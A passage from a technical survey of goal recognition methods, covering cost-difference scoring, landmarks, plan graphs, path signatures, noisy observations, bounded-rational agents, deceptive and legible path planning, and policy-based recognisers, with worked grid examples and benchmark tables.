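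Ramírez and Geffner dropped the simpler formula in 2010 because of cases like B. Masters and Sardina answer that the original formula has little advantage, since it does not count paths either. On a map with two optimal paths to one goal and 3,003 to another, both formulas rank the two goals equally. The exception never came up in Masters and Sardina's randomly generated problems, which used large grids with many equally short paths. It would probably come up more often in a railway network, where there is often only one shortest route.

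The simpler formulas also change the probabilities. With β = 1 and equal priors, goal D has a posterior of about 1% using D₁ and 4% using D₂. The gap grows on long journeys, where D₂ becomes strongly negative for many goals and their likelihoods all approach 1. Masters and Sardina reduce this distortion by adding a constant of 800 to D₂. The guarantee about rankings assumes equal priors, because unequal priors can change the order of goals whose likelihoods have moved closer together.

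D₂ also ignores how the agent reached its position. Someone who has zigzagged between the gates of an airport gets the same probabilities as someone who walked straight to the same spot. In return, a security team that knows the entrances and gates can compute the probabilities for every location in advance and look them up when a person appears. It can even calculate a distance from a gate G within which that gate is certain to rank first. This is the smallest value, over all other gates G′, of

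(c(G, G′) + c(s, G) − c(s, G′)) / 2

If gates A and B are 9 units apart, and the entrance is 8 units from A and 11 from B, then A is sure to rank first when the agent is less than 3 units from it, and B when the agent is less than 6 units from it. Farther away, a gate may still rank first, but the team would have to check.

In tests on maps of connected rooms, with a random half of the locations on an optimal path visible, the original formula took an average of 83 seconds per problem, compared with 3.5 seconds for D₁ and 3.1 for D₂. Much of the original formula's time was spent finding a second optimal path that avoided the observations, so a better search might narrow the gap.

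The step from D₁ to D₂ works because a location on a map fully describes the situation. Tasks such as cooking need other shortcuts. Seeing a cook put down a pan does not reveal what is in the fridge, so the cost of the remaining plan still depends on actions the recogniser may have missed.

### Landmarks

Pereira and colleagues avoid planning by using landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. Their method extracts a list of landmarks for each candidate goal before the agent acts. As the agent acts, the method only has to mark which landmarks have been reached. One observed action can confirm several landmarks, because its preconditions must have been true just before it and its effects just after. For example, "put E on D" confirms that the agent was holding E and that E is now on D.

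The completion score, which Gusmão and colleagues also used, is the share of a goal's landmarks that have been achieved. A second score weights each landmark by its uniqueness, which is 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that share it. It is the total weight of the achieved landmarks divided by the total weight of all the goal's landmarks.

One of their examples has towers that spell RED, BED or SAD from the top down. Suppose D starts on top of B, E starts on top of A, and R and S stand alone on the table. The recogniser sees the agent move D to the table, put E on D and pick up R. Counting only facts about what the agent must hold and where the blocks of the word must end up, the landmarks are:

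- RED: holding D, D on the table, holding E, E on D, holding R, R on E
- BED: holding D, D on the table, holding E, E on D, holding B, B on E
- SAD: holding D, D on the table, holding E, holding A, A on D, holding S, S on A

The landmarks for SAD include "holding E" because the agent has to lift E off A before it can use A. The agent has achieved five of six landmarks for RED, four of six for BED and three of seven for SAD, so the completion scores are 0.83, 0.67 and 0.43. Most of BED's score comes from landmarks it shares with RED. With uniqueness weights, the scores become 0.71, 0.43 and 0.20, which separates RED more clearly from BED.

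Pereira and colleagues also use landmarks as a filter. They discard goals with too few achieved landmarks, then run a slower recogniser on the rest. If 4 of 20 goals remain, the cost-difference method needs 8 planner runs instead of 40.

Neither score accounts for action costs. Picking up S and putting it down again on the way to RED does not lower RED's score, which makes the scores tolerant of noise. But the scores also cannot use the fact that an action would be a long detour for one of the goals. They are of little use in open space, which has few landmarks because an agent can walk around any given cell. On the small grid, the only landmarks are the start and the goal itself. Masters and Sardina describe a later method that addresses this by drawing a box around each goal, which the agent has to enter before it can reach the goal.

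### Linear programming over action counts

Linear programming brings action costs back into the calculation without searching for a plan. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* uses a variable Yₐ for the number of times a plan contains action a. A solver minimises the total cost, Σ c(a)Yₐ, subject to conditions that every plan must meet. On a map, for example, a plan must enter each cell as often as it leaves it, except at the start and the goal. The result may be lower than the cost of the cheapest plan, but never higher.

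The recogniser can solve this program once per goal before the agent acts. When observations arrive, it adds the condition that Yₐ is at least the number of times it saw action a, and solves the program again. The increase in the program's optimal value estimates the detour. To allow for a faulty sensor, the modeller can let the program leave out a certain share of the observations. A computer can solve a linear program in polynomial time, but no known method can do the same for optimal planning in general.

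Action counts lose the connection between the actions. Suppose the recogniser sees a single move on the small grid, the step left into the top left corner where A is. An agent heading for D would have to walk up there and back, so its shortest plan would take 14 moves instead of 2. But the program can combine the two moves from the start to D with a separate loop in the corner, one step left and one step right. Every cell still balances, and the total is only 4. The estimated detour is therefore 2 instead of 12, although D still ranks below A, which has no detour. The counts also leave out the order of actions, so taking the bread before the knife looks the same as taking the knife first.

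Adding conditions to the program can bring the estimate closer to the true cost. For example, if every plan must use at least one action from a particular set, the program can require this. Each added condition makes the program larger, so the modeller has to trade some speed for accuracy.

### Costs spread through a plan graph

*A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates* (E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith, 2015) estimates costs from a plan graph, which alternates between layers of facts and layers of actions. The first layer contains the facts that are true at the start. The second contains every action those facts allow, the third contains the facts those actions could produce, and so on.

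The method passes cost estimates from layer to layer. To reach a fact, the agent must pay for the cheapest action that produces it, plus whatever it takes to meet that action's preconditions. Adding up the costs of several facts can be misleading, though, because one action may help with two of them or undo one while achieving the other. The method therefore stores a correction for each pair of facts:

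I(p, q) = cost(p and q) − cost(p) − cost(q)

The correction for a pair of facts is negative if achieving them together has a lower total cost than achieving them separately, positive if they interfere, and infinite if they cannot both be true. The estimated cost of a goal is the sum of the costs of its facts and the corrections for all pairs of those facts.

All of this can happen before the agent acts. Once observations arrive, the method removes the facts and actions that conflict with them and passes the costs through the smaller graph. It then compares the new estimate with the old one, as in D₁.

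E-Martín and colleagues illustrate this with three abstract actions that could stand for photographing an egg (cost 2), cracking it into a bowl (cost 1) and frying it (cost 3). There is only one egg. The agent is observed taking the photograph and later frying the egg. For the goal "photograph and fried egg", the estimated cost is 6 before the observations and 5 after them. For "photograph and bowl of raw egg", the estimate becomes infinite because the raw egg is gone. The method therefore picks the right goal, but its estimate of 5 is wrong. The true cost is 6 both before and after the observations, since observing actions cannot lower the minimum cost of reaching a goal.

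Their tests used six of Ramírez and Geffner's domains, with 15 problems in each. At 50% observability:

- On the hacker problems, the plan graph took 0.2 seconds, against 214 for an optimal planner, and ranked the true goal top in 93% of problems instead of 100%.
- In the logistics domain, it took 1.2 seconds against 19, and top-rank accuracy was 53% instead of 67%.
- On block words, it took 1.3 seconds against 508, but top-rank accuracy fell from 100% to 40%.
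- On the grid with keys, it took 97 seconds and was slower than the optimal planner, which took 80.

Ties partly explain the drop on block words. The optimal planner left an average of 4.1 words tied for first place, while the plan graph usually returned one. Dividing top-rank accuracy by the number of words returned gives a precision of about 25% for the planner and 38% for the plan graph. With a tenth of the actions visible, the planner returned 11.5 words on average and the plan graph 1.7, and both had a precision below 10%.

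The same experiments support Masters and Sardina's first simplification outside path-planning. Using c(G) in place of c(G, ¬O), with the same optimal planner, cut the time on block words from 508 to 380 seconds. The substitution did not lower top-rank accuracy in any of the six domains at 50% observability.

### Replanning only when necessary

A robot crossing a room can be in infinitely many positions, and the original cost difference does not suit such a space. If the best path to a goal passes through an observed point, another path can miss that point by a tiny distance and have almost the same cost. Standard motion planners also cannot search for a path that must miss at least one of a set of points.

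*Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) therefore scores each goal by the ratio c(G) / c(G, O), which Persiani and Hellström also use. The planner finds an ideal path to each goal before the agent moves. When an observation arrives, the planner only has to plan from the agent's latest position to each goal, because the recogniser already has the path up to that point. This takes |G|(|O| + 1) planner runs in total, about half as many as the original method.

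Two more rules reduce the planning further. The first determines whether to replan. If the new observation is closer to the stored path for the goal currently ranked most likely than to any other goal's path, the recogniser keeps that goal ranked first and does not replan. Instead, it finds the point on each stored path nearest to the agent and keeps only the path from there on.

The second rule removes a goal if the angle between the agent's last movement and the stored path to that goal exceeds a threshold, which was 120° in the tests. Removal is permanent, so the recogniser may discard the true goal for the rest of the run if the agent has to double back around a wall.

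Vered and Kaminka tested the rules on 220 navigation problems in a three-dimensional environment, each with ten candidate goals:

| Version | Planner runs | Planning time | True goal ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replan at every observation | 265 | 105 s | 20% |
| Skip unnecessary replanning | 149 | 50 s | 34% |
| Remove unlikely goals | 151 | 75 s | 41% |
| Both rules | 91 | 36 s | 40% |
| Never replan | 9 | 7 s | 10% |

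Doing less planning made the recogniser more accurate, up to a point. The planner had only one second per run and returned paths slightly longer than the shortest possible. Vered and Kaminka suggest that removing a goal also removes the errors its poor paths would have added to the ranking. Never replanning was much worse, because an agent can leave the stored path and still be heading for the same goal.

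The gains shrank with nine more goals added close to existing ones. Both rules together still halved the planning time, but the true goal came first only 26% of the time, compared with 20% for full replanning. An agent heading for one of two neighbouring goals rarely turns away from the other, so there is little evidence for removing it.

In a separate test, a simulated football robot had to move to a position that depended on where its teammate was going. With goal recognition, even without the two rules, the robot took an average of about 16 seconds across 12 combinations of starting point and destination. It took 23 seconds if it waited for the teammate to arrive and 9 if it knew the destination from the start.

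### Path signatures and time warping

Even one planner run per goal can be too slow if the planner must account for a robot's speed and turning circle. Tesch, Amado and Meneguzzi report in *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) that computing the probability of a single goal after a single observation can take many minutes. They instead store approximate trajectories to each goal in advance and measure how far the observed positions are from them, so no planner is needed while the agent is moving.

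Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, keep the stored trajectories but compare their shapes instead of their raw positions. A path signature is a list of numbers that summarises a path. The first level contains the total change in each coordinate. The second contains a number for each ordered pair of coordinates, which adds up the change so far in one coordinate multiplied by each small change in the other:

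S(i, j) = ∫ (xᵢ − xᵢ at the start) dxⱼ

Suppose an agent walks from (0, 0) to (−3, 4). Whether it goes up first or left first, x changes by −3 and y by 4 in total. But S(y, x) multiplies each sideways movement by the height reached so far. It is 4 × (−3) = −12 if the agent goes up first, and 0 if it goes left first, because its height is still 0 when it moves sideways. The signature therefore reflects the order of the movements. Its length does not depend on the length of the path, and for two coordinates and two levels it has seven numbers, including a leading 1.

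Tesch and colleagues rely on the theorem that different trajectories have different signatures. The theorem requires all of the signature's infinitely many levels, and it counts a step out and straight back as no movement. Their method keeps only two levels, so different trajectories can have the same signature.

Before the agent moves, the method generates up to 15 trajectories per goal and computes a signature for each trajectory up to each time step. It stores the signatures in a tree, where trajectories that begin the same way share a branch. It merges nearly identical branches and removes steps that hardly change the signature. While the agent moves, the method computes the signature of the observed path and its distance d from each branch at the same time step. The branch's likelihood is 1 − exp(−1/d²), which falls from 1 toward 0 as the distance grows. A goal's likelihood is the highest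 among its branches.

Comparing trajectories at the same time steps works only if the agent moves at the same pace as the stored trajectory. If the stored positions are 0, 1, 2, 3 and the agent moves half as fast, its positions are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. At the fourth step the agent is at 1 while the stored trajectory is at 3, although both follow the same route. Dynamic time warping solves this by letting one step in either sequence match several in the other. It fills a table with the distances between all pairs of steps and finds the path from the first pair to the last with the smallest total distance. In this example, that total is zero. The recogniser compares sequences of signatures instead of positions.

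Tesch and colleagues compared both versions with earlier methods on maps from the game StarCraft, where a simulated robot drives to one of seven possible destinations, and on a collection of standard planning tasks. "Mirroring" means replanning for every goal at every observation, and "replan and remove" adds Vered and Kaminka's two rules. The times are averages in seconds, before and during observation:

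| Method | Maps: precision | Maps: before | Maps: during | Tasks: precision | Tasks: before | Tasks: during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 38.7% | 2,900 | 12,000 | 47.3% | 4.6 | 80.4 |
| Replan and remove | 42.1% | 2,800 | 5,900 | – | – | – |
| Landmark completion | – | – | – | 44.8% | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Mirroring with landmarks | – | – | – | 48.2% | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Stored trajectories | 47.9% | 170 | 0.039 | 49.2% | 33.7 | 0.064 |
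| Path signatures | 50.7% | 330 | 0.030 | 52.0% | 60.6 | 10.1 |
| Path signatures with time warping | 53.6% | 280 | 20.5 | 51.9% | 62.9 | 97.6 |

Storing trajectories in advance makes the largest difference on the maps, cutting the time during observation from hours to a fraction of a second and also improving precision. Path signatures add about three percentage points, and time warping adds another three but takes 20 seconds. Standard deviations across problems were around nine points, so the gains from path signatures and time warping are less certain than the gain in speed. Time warping did not help when the recogniser had seen only the first seventh of the path.

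Guessing among seven destinations would give a precision of 14%, compared with the method's roughly 50%, which includes guesses made early in the journey. Tesch and colleagues also report an "accuracy" of 85.9% for path signatures and 86.7% with time warping. Since the method names one destination each time, these figures are consistent with per-goal accuracy. By this measure, plain path signatures score slightly below the older stored-trajectory method, which scores 86.4%.

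Path signatures suit the planning tasks less well. The method has to turn each state into a list of ones and zeros, with one digit per fact, and a path through such lists has no meaningful shape. Merging similar branches made the results worse, and time warping didn't improve them. Landmark completion was about 18 times faster than path signatures during observation, but its precision was seven points lower. Stored trajectories were faster still and came within three points of path signatures' precision, but they took half a minute to prepare.

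## Agents that do not act as the model predicts

A planning-based recogniser compares the agent's behaviour with a model, so it can fail whenever the model is wrong about the agent or its surroundings. A sensor may report something that never happened. The agent may waste steps, plan badly or try to mislead the recogniser, and the description of the kitchen may have gaps. Masters and Vered examine many assumptions that can fail in these ways in *What's the Context?*, beyond the familiar ones about whether the agent cooperates or knows about the recogniser.

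### False and missing observations

The cost-difference method looks for a plan that contains every observation. If a faulty sensor reports an action that no plan for the true goal can include, the method gives that goal a probability of zero. Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, let a plan ignore observations for a price. They score each plan π by

V(π) = cost(π) + b₁M + b₂N

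N is the number of observations that the plan does not explain. M is the number of facts that the plan makes true but that a sensor failed to report. In the experiments, b₁ was 2 and b₂ was 4, so the penalty for ignoring a report was twice the penalty for assuming that a sensor had missed something.

An ordinary planner can minimise this score if the modeller adds two actions for each observation. "Explain" adds nothing to the score but requires the observed fact to be true, while "discard" adds b₂. The planner must apply one of them to each observation, in order. On the small grid from the first section, suppose the sensor correctly reports the agent two cells above the start, then wrongly reports it at D, then correctly reports it three cells above the start. A detour through D on the way to B would add eight moves, while discarding the report adds as much to the score as four moves. The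 best plan for B therefore goes straight up and discards the false report.

The penalty for missing observations makes sense if the sensors usually work, but it can mislead otherwise. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, point out that it disadvantages distant goals, since a longer plan has more actions that the sensors can miss.

Sohrabi and colleagues also avoid relying on a single best plan. They run a planner once to produce a sample of plans for all the goals together, either the 1,000 lowest-cost plans or 50 that differ substantially from one another. Each plan gets a weight of 1 minus its share of the sample's total score, and a goal's probability is the combined weight of its plans. With 1,000 plans, every share is tiny, so the weights are nearly equal and a goal's probability is close to the fraction of sampled plans that reach it,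 unless a scaling constant increases the differences.

In the tests, Sohrabi and colleagues added two false observations to each sequence, which made up about 12% of the total. They report how often the true goal had either the highest probability or one above 0.05. By that measure the diverse plans reached 79%, the cheapest plans 46% and the cost-difference method 35%. But 0.05 is a low bar, especially with two candidate goals. Counting only first place, and averaging over four levels of observability, the gap is smaller:

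| Domain | Candidate goals | Cost difference | 1,000 cheapest plans | 50 diverse plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | 20 | 27% | 9% | 39% |
| Campus | 2 | 93% | 80% | 56% |
| Kitchen | 3 | 7% | 36% | 64% |
| Grid with keys | 5 | 1% | 32% | 36% |
| Average | | 32% | 39% | 49% |

On the campus problems, the version using diverse plans did little better than chance. On the kitchen and grid problems, the cost-difference method left nearly all the goals tied for first place, and the scores are so low that these ties must have counted as failures. The version using the lowest-cost plans did badly on the hacker problems mainly because its planner ran out of time.

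A learned component can also help with noise. *Robust neurosymbolic goal and plan recognition* combines a domain model with machine learning. When observations were both noisy and sparse, the combination outperformed methods that use only one of the two.

### Agents that waste steps

An agent can look inefficient even when every sensor works. The cost-difference formula allows for this through β, which the designer has to set in advance. Masters and Sardina prove that if wasted steps add equally to the cost of every goal, the recogniser's confidence in its answer rises as the agent wastes more steps, when ideally it would fall.

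If two goals have cost differences of 0 and 2, equal priors and β = 1, their likelihoods are 0.50 and 0.12, so the first goal has a posterior of 0.81. If the agent then walks in a circle for ten steps, the cost differences become 10 and 12. Both likelihoods are now tiny, but the first is 7.4 times the second instead of 4.2 times. The first goal's posterior therefore rises to 0.88, although the agent has only wasted time.

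The ratio c(G) / c(G, O), which Vered and Kaminka use, has a different flaw: it favors distant goals when the agent wastes steps. If one goal is 5 steps away and another is 20, and the agent wastes 40 steps before setting off, the ratios are 5/45 and 20/60. This makes the distant goal three times as likely as the near one, although nothing the agent did suggests it is heading there.

Masters and Sardina turn the ratio into a measure of how rational the agent has looked so far:

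RM = the highest value of c(G) / c(G, O) over all candidate goals

The measure RM equals 1 if the observations fit an optimal plan for at least one goal, and falls if they are wasteful for every goal. Peeling potatoes is wasteful if a cook wants fried eggs, but RM stays high because the peeling fits an optimal plan for boiled potatoes. RM falls if the cook gets out a frying pan, peels potatoes and opens a can of soup. The recogniser then sets β = RM^γ, where γ controls how quickly confidence drops, and makes each goal's probability proportional to exp(−βD). This exponential replaces the earlier likelihood 1 / (1 + exp(βD)), which caused the rise in confidence.

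In one example, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid sets off efficiently towards one of three goals, then keeps walking in a loop back to the same cell. The leading goal's probability changes as follows, with γ = 2:

| Visit to the cell | β after adjustment | Adjusted method | Cost difference, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 2nd | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 3rd | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
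| 10th | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

In a second example, the agent zigzags. The cost-difference method with β = 1 gives one goal a probability of 0.98. A little later, it gives another goal a probability above 0.99. The adjusted method gives the same two goals probabilities of 0.63 and 0.60.

With equal priors, the adjustment never changes the order of the goals, so it cannot improve top-rank accuracy. It is useful to a robot that waits until it is sure enough to act. Masters and Sardina demonstrate it on these two invented paths rather than on a benchmark. The wasted steps also stay in the record, so confidence returns slowly when the agent gets back on course, a problem they leave for future research. They continue this research in the journal article *Expecting the unexpected* (2021).

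When the agent is efficient, the exponential makes the posterior less accurate. In the earlier example with goals M, L and R, it gives M a posterior of 0.79 after the first move up, whereas counting paths gives 0.47.

### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

Lowering β treats wasted steps as random, but they often have a cause. Someone who walks to a locked door and then goes back for the key probably did not think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, build this into the model of the agent:

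1. The agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops planning. In most of the tests the average was 38.
2. It searches from its current state and favours states that are cheap to reach and look close to the goal, with some randomness.
3. When the budget runs out, it follows the partial plan it has found.
4. It plans again when the partial plan ends or something unexpected happens.

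The agent may change its plan many times, but it keeps the same goal. Inferring goals that change is a separate problem.

The method recognises the goal by keeping a set of guesses called particles. Each particle contains a goal and a partial plan that an agent with that goal might be following. When a new observation arrives, the method extends only the plans that have run out, then gives more weight to the particles that predicted the observation well. The total weight of the particles for a goal is that goal's probability. From time to time, the method drops unlikely particles and copies likely ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal if the agent is now near it, or replace part of a plan, starting near the point where the plan diverged from the agent's behaviour.

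Because partial plans can lead to dead ends, the method can recognise an agent's goal even when the agent fails to reach it. In one test, a maze contains a red, a yellow and a blue gem. Each key opens one door and cannot be used again. The agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze. It then uses its key on the first door on the way to the blue gem and can no longer reach that gem.

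Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a cost-based recogniser adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's. It assumes that the agent can still reach every goal, so after the mistake it returned to equal probabilities for all three gems. When the agent failed in another attempt, the recogniser chose the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. The particle method chose the blue gem both times. A short search guided by distance to the blue gem easily produces a plan to open the nearest door, so the model predicts this mistake from an agent that wants that gem.

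They compared these inferences with those of eight people, who watched ten routes through the maze and judged the agent's goal every six steps. Six of the routes were inefficient or failed. The correlation with the average human judgement was 0.89 for the particle method and 0.51 for a method based on inverse reinforcement learning. The second method assumes that the agent knows the best route but sometimes takes a random step. When the agent turned back for a forgotten key, people changed their minds quickly, but the second method still favoured the wrong gem because it treated the retreat as random. The difference between the methods is large, but this is a pilot study with only eight people and one type of maze.

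The cost-based recogniser was more accurate than the particle method on ordinary test problems, but took up to 30 times as long. Three-quarters of the way through inefficient routes, the particle method ranked the true goal first in 70% of the gem problems and 97% of the block-word problems, against 83% and 100% for the cost-based recogniser. Most of the test domains did not allow irreversible mistakes, so these scores hardly measure how well either method recognises failed attempts. When five human volunteers provided the actions, the particle method reached 79% on routes with three candidate goals and 73% on block moves with five.

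### Incomplete descriptions of the domain

The agent may also behave sensibly when the recogniser has a poor model of its world. The modeller may not know, for example, whether opening the oven requires a free hand. Pereira handles this by letting an action have *possible* preconditions and effects alongside the known ones. Each possible item may or may not be real, so ten of them allow 1,024 complete models, which is far too many to plan with separately.

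Pereira therefore adapts the landmark scores, which avoid planning. The method extracts landmarks from an optimistic plan graph, which assumes that uncertain effects help the agent and uncertain preconditions do not block its actions. It then uses both the landmarks that follow from the known parts of the model and those that depend on the uncertain parts. The adapted scores recognised goals more accurately than the original ones at most levels of incompleteness.

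Pereira created the test problems by removing facts from complete models and marking them as possible, so the models given to the recogniser showed where the gaps were. A modeller who forgot that the oven door needs a free hand would not mark anything, so nothing in the model would indicate the gap.

Models learned from data have a different weakness, in that they are slightly wrong everywhere. For continuous movement, Pereira trained neural networks on past observations to predict the next state, then used them in place of the true equations of motion. Both the cost-difference method and the ratio method can plan with these networks. Pereira tested both methods on three control problems and two navigation problems, and found that recognition stayed accurate compared with existing methods, despite the prediction errors.

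### Agents that hide their goal or make it plain

An agent that knows how the recogniser works can choose its route to influence the result. Masters and Sardina studied this in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), in which an agent tries to keep the recogniser from identifying its destination before it arrives. The agent can hide its real goal by taking a route that leaves more than one goal plausible, or it can make a false goal look more likely than the real one.

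The small grid allows both. Suppose the agent is going to A and the recogniser ranks goals by D₂, which uses only the latest position. If the agent starts by moving left, A immediately ranks above the other goals. If it walks straight up the middle column to B, then A, B and C stay tied for four moves, and A ranks above the others only when the agent turns left. B's cell is the last deceptive point, the last place on the path where A is not the only top-ranked goal. The route takes six moves, the minimum for A, so the deception does not lengthen the path.

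The agent can suggest a false goal by taking one step right from B's cell, which makes C look most likely, before turning back towards A. This adds two moves to its path.

Neither trick works right up to the end. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes a radius around the true goal within which deception is no longer worthwhile, so the agent should go straight to the goal. For A on the small grid, this radius is 2, using the same formula the airport security team used to tell when a gate was certain to rank first. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that a robot has trouble deceiving a recogniser that sees all its actions, because the robot must eventually achieve its true goal.

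These results assume a recogniser that does not suspect deception. Masters and Sardina's rationality measure might flag the step towards C as suspicious, because it wastes moves whatever the goal. It would not flag the walk up the middle, which is optimal. Earlier research that they cite found that people who try to draw a deceptive path usually draw spirals or zigzags, which the measure would detect, but a planner can find less conspicuous options.

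Later research has extended deception beyond path planning for a single agent. In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Pereira and colleagues construct deceptive plans for general planning problems, using landmarks and states that lie between several goals. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) studies groups of agents and identifies exaggeration and ambiguity as the two practical strategies in earlier research.

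Legible planning instead tries to make the agent's goal easy to recognise. Persiani and Hellström give the example of a rescue robot that searches a building while a commander follows its position on a grid map. The commander's map shows no obstacles and several rooms where the robot might be heading. The robot's most efficient route passes close to other rooms. Its legible route avoids heading towards them, even though it has to cross some obstacles. The robot chooses this route by running a goal recogniser on its estimate of the commander's map and favouring plans for which the recogniser gives its true goal a high probability at every step.

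The extra length needed to make a plan more legible varies greatly between domains. When the planner could choose freely among 200 plans, the block-stacking plans it chose were 2.4 times as legible as the shortest plan, but 6.2 times as long. On the campus problems, legibility rose by a third and length by a tenth. A small penalty for length cut the block-stacking plans to 2.5 times the minimum length, but also reduced the gain in legibility to 24%. On the hacker problems, the shortest plan was already as legible as any other.

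Persiani and Hellström measured legibility with their own recogniser rather than with people, who may interpret movement differently. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* discusses experiments in which people often recognised the goal of a far-from-optimal movement quickly and took longer to recognise the goal of an optimal one. A recogniser that treats more efficient movements as clearer would predict the opposite.

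### Test plans that all come from a planner

Most of the test data for goal recognition comes from planners, usually with one plan per goal. A planner breaks ties the same way each time. If it always moves up before moving left, a recogniser is never tested on an agent that reaches the same goal by moving left first. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) therefore used a planner called SymK to generate five different plans for each goal in Ramírez and Geffner's problems, then hid some of the actions in each plan at random.

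They count the share of the five versions in which the recogniser finds the right goal, and call the recogniser resilient on that goal if the share reaches a chosen threshold. In one block-stacking problem with half of the actions visible, Pereira and colleagues' landmark method was right for only one version in five. Across all the problems, its precision fell as the threshold rose:

| Actions visible | Right in at least 1 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 |
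|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The fall from 57% to 13% is more meaningful than the 81% precision that Abdelwahed and colleagues also list for a threshold of zero at 10% observability. Every goal passes a threshold of zero, whatever the recogniser outputs.

Much of the decline comes from the stricter scoring, though they take it as evidence that the landmark method depends on the old planners' habits. A goal that the method recognises in three of five versions passes three of the five possible thresholds, so averaging over the thresholds gives roughly the same score as counting each version separately. Averaged this way, per-goal accuracy is about 82% with a tenth of the actions visible and 96% with half, compared with 85% and 95% on the old data. The new plans were therefore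 hardly more difficult on average.

The method is still inconsistent when given few actions, and a test with one plan per goal cannot reveal this. The five versions differ in both the plan and which actions remain visible, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on consistency. If the recogniser is given only one or two of a plan's 15 actions, the choice of actions may matter more than the choice of plan. SymK searches for the most efficient plans, so the new data tests a wider range of efficient agents but provides little evidence about how the method handles a cook who forgets the eggs and has to go back to the fridge.

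## Comparing behaviour with learned policies

The 2010 method evaluates an agent's behaviour as a whole by comparing two complete plans for each goal. A recogniser with a policy for each goal can evaluate each observed action separately by looking up how likely an agent with that goal would be to take it. Computing a policy usually takes far more computation than finding two plans, but nearly all of that computation can happen before the agent acts.

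### From plan costs to action probabilities

Ramírez and Geffner used policies in their 2011 paper because an agent that is uncertain about the world cannot follow a fixed plan. In the earlier drawers problem, a person searches three drawers for item A, item B or both. A has a 60% chance of being in drawer 1 and a 40% chance of being in drawer 2. B is probably in drawer 2, with a 10% chance of being in drawer 1. When the person looks in the right drawer, they overlook the item one time in five. Their next action depends on what the last drawer seemed to contain, so no single sequence of actions is optimal.

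For each goal G, a planner therefore computes a value function V_G(b). This is the expected cost of reaching G when the agent has the belief b, a probability for each possible state of the world. The expected cost of starting with action a, written Q_G(a, b), is the cost of a plus the expected value of V_G afterwards. As in 2010, the method assumes that a higher cost makes a choice exponentially less likely:

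P(a | b, G) = exp(−βQ_G(a, b)) / Σ exp(−βQ_G(a′, b))

The paper omits the minus sign, but without it the most expensive action would be the most likely.

If two actions have expected costs of 4 and 6, and β is 1, the agent chooses the first with probability 0.88. The 2010 method gives the same probability for a cost difference of −2 because it uses the same formula. It applies the formula once, to a choice between two whole plans, while the 2011 method applies it at every step.

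Suppose the recogniser sees the person open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. Someone looking for A would sensibly start with drawer 1, which has a 0.6 chance of containing it. Finding nothing there lowers that chance to 0.23, so drawer 2 is the better choice. If that search fails too, the chances return to 0.6 for drawer 1 and 0.4 for drawer 2, and it makes sense to try drawer 1 again. Someone looking for B would probably have started with drawer 2. The method raises the probability that the goal is A from 0.4 to 0.53, and lowers B from 0.4 to 0.31 and "both" from 0.2 to 0.16.

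The recogniser in this example does not observe what the person finds, and it may also miss actions. Ramírez and Geffner handle both problems by simulating up to 10,000 complete episodes for each goal, choosing actions with the probabilities above. The likelihood of the observations is the share of episodes that contain the observed actions in the right order.

With 30% of the actions visible, the method found the true goal in 77% of the drawers problems and in 73% of problems where an agent cooked one of five dishes. With 70% visible, these rates rose to 93% and 95%. The agents followed the recogniser's own value functions, so its model of their behaviour was exactly right. Computing the value functions for all the goals took 3 to 10 seconds, but processing a sequence of observations took 25 to 95 seconds.

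### The log-likelihood of a sequence

The calculation is much simpler if the recogniser sees every state and action. The probability of the sequence is then a product over its steps:

P(O | G) = Π π_G(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The transition probability p depends on the world and is the same for every goal, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Only the policy is left, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

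L(G) = Σ log π_G(aₜ | sₜ)

The posterior probability of each goal G is proportional to P(G) exp(L(G)). For the two upward moves on the small grid, L is 0 for B, −1.39 for A and C, and minus infinity for D. These values give the same posteriors as in the first section.

Every step adds a term to the log-likelihood, so repeated moves keep adding evidence. In the earlier example with goals M, L and R, the cost-difference method left the probability of M at 0.47 throughout. If an agent heading for L or R is equally likely to move up or sideways, the log-likelihood method gives M a probability of 0.50 after one upward move, then 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89 after the next three.

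Missing steps weaken the score. Suppose the recogniser receives only the agent's fourth move up the middle column of the small grid, from the cell just below B. Adding up the observed steps gives B a posterior of 0.50, because an agent heading for A or C would make that move half the time. But such an agent would also have needed three upward moves in a row to reach that cell, which happens one time in eight. Including this evidence raises B's posterior to 0.89. The 2011 simulations include it, but most later learned recognisers score only the observed steps.

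### One Q-table per goal

Amado and colleagues removed the need to describe what each action requires and changes. Their method, GRAQL (goal recognition as Q-learning), learns a table of values for each goal by trial and error in a simulator. Each table has an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each attempted action, the learner adjusts the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + 0.9 max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

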